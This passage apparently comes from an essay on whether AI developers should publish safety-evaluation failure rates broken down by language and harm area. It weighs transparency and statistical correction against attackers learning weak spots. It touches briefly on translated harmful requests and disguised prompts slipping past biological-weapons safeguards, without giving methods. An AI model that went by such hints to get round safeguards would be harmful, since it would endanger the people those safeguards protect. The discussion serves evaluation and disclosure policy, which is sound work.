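The main argument for publishing every slice is that it shows readers how many comparisons were made, which they need to know to correct for them. Publication also lets other people combine results. Another evaluator who finds 8 failures in 100 in L has much better evidence if the first 9 failures are on record, and good results are as useful for this as bad ones. The people who speak L bear the risk, so they have the strongest claim to know how little testing has been done in L.

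One argument against publishing weak slices is that attackers would learn where to start. How much this matters depends on what they could find out themselves. Anyone with access to a public model and translation software can try 100 harmful requests in L within minutes, so hiding the result protects very little. But an expert may need weeks to discover a particular disguise that gets past the safeguards on biological weapons. The usual practice for software security flaws would suit such cases well: tell the developer first and publish after a fix. In the meantime, the developer can state how many slices it has withheld and give the full results to regulators and outside evaluators. The EU's Code similarly allows developers to omit from their public summaries details that would undermine their safeguards.

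Naming a weak area without giving its failure rate is a poor compromise. Anthropic's remark about illegal substances points attackers to the right subject, but readers have to use the combined rate to estimate how serious the problem is.

The other argument against publication is that people will misread the results. If a model failed 5% of the time in all 112 of Anthropic's combinations of area and language, and each had 32 prompts, about eight combinations would still show failure rates of 12.5% or more by chance. A journalist could mistakenly report those eight as real weaknesses. Leaving out the table would prevent that, but readers would then assume that the overall 5% applies to every language. It would be better to publish broader slices with enough prompts in each, put the interval in the same cell as the rate so that they are copied together, and release the 112 small counts as a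 data file for analysis.
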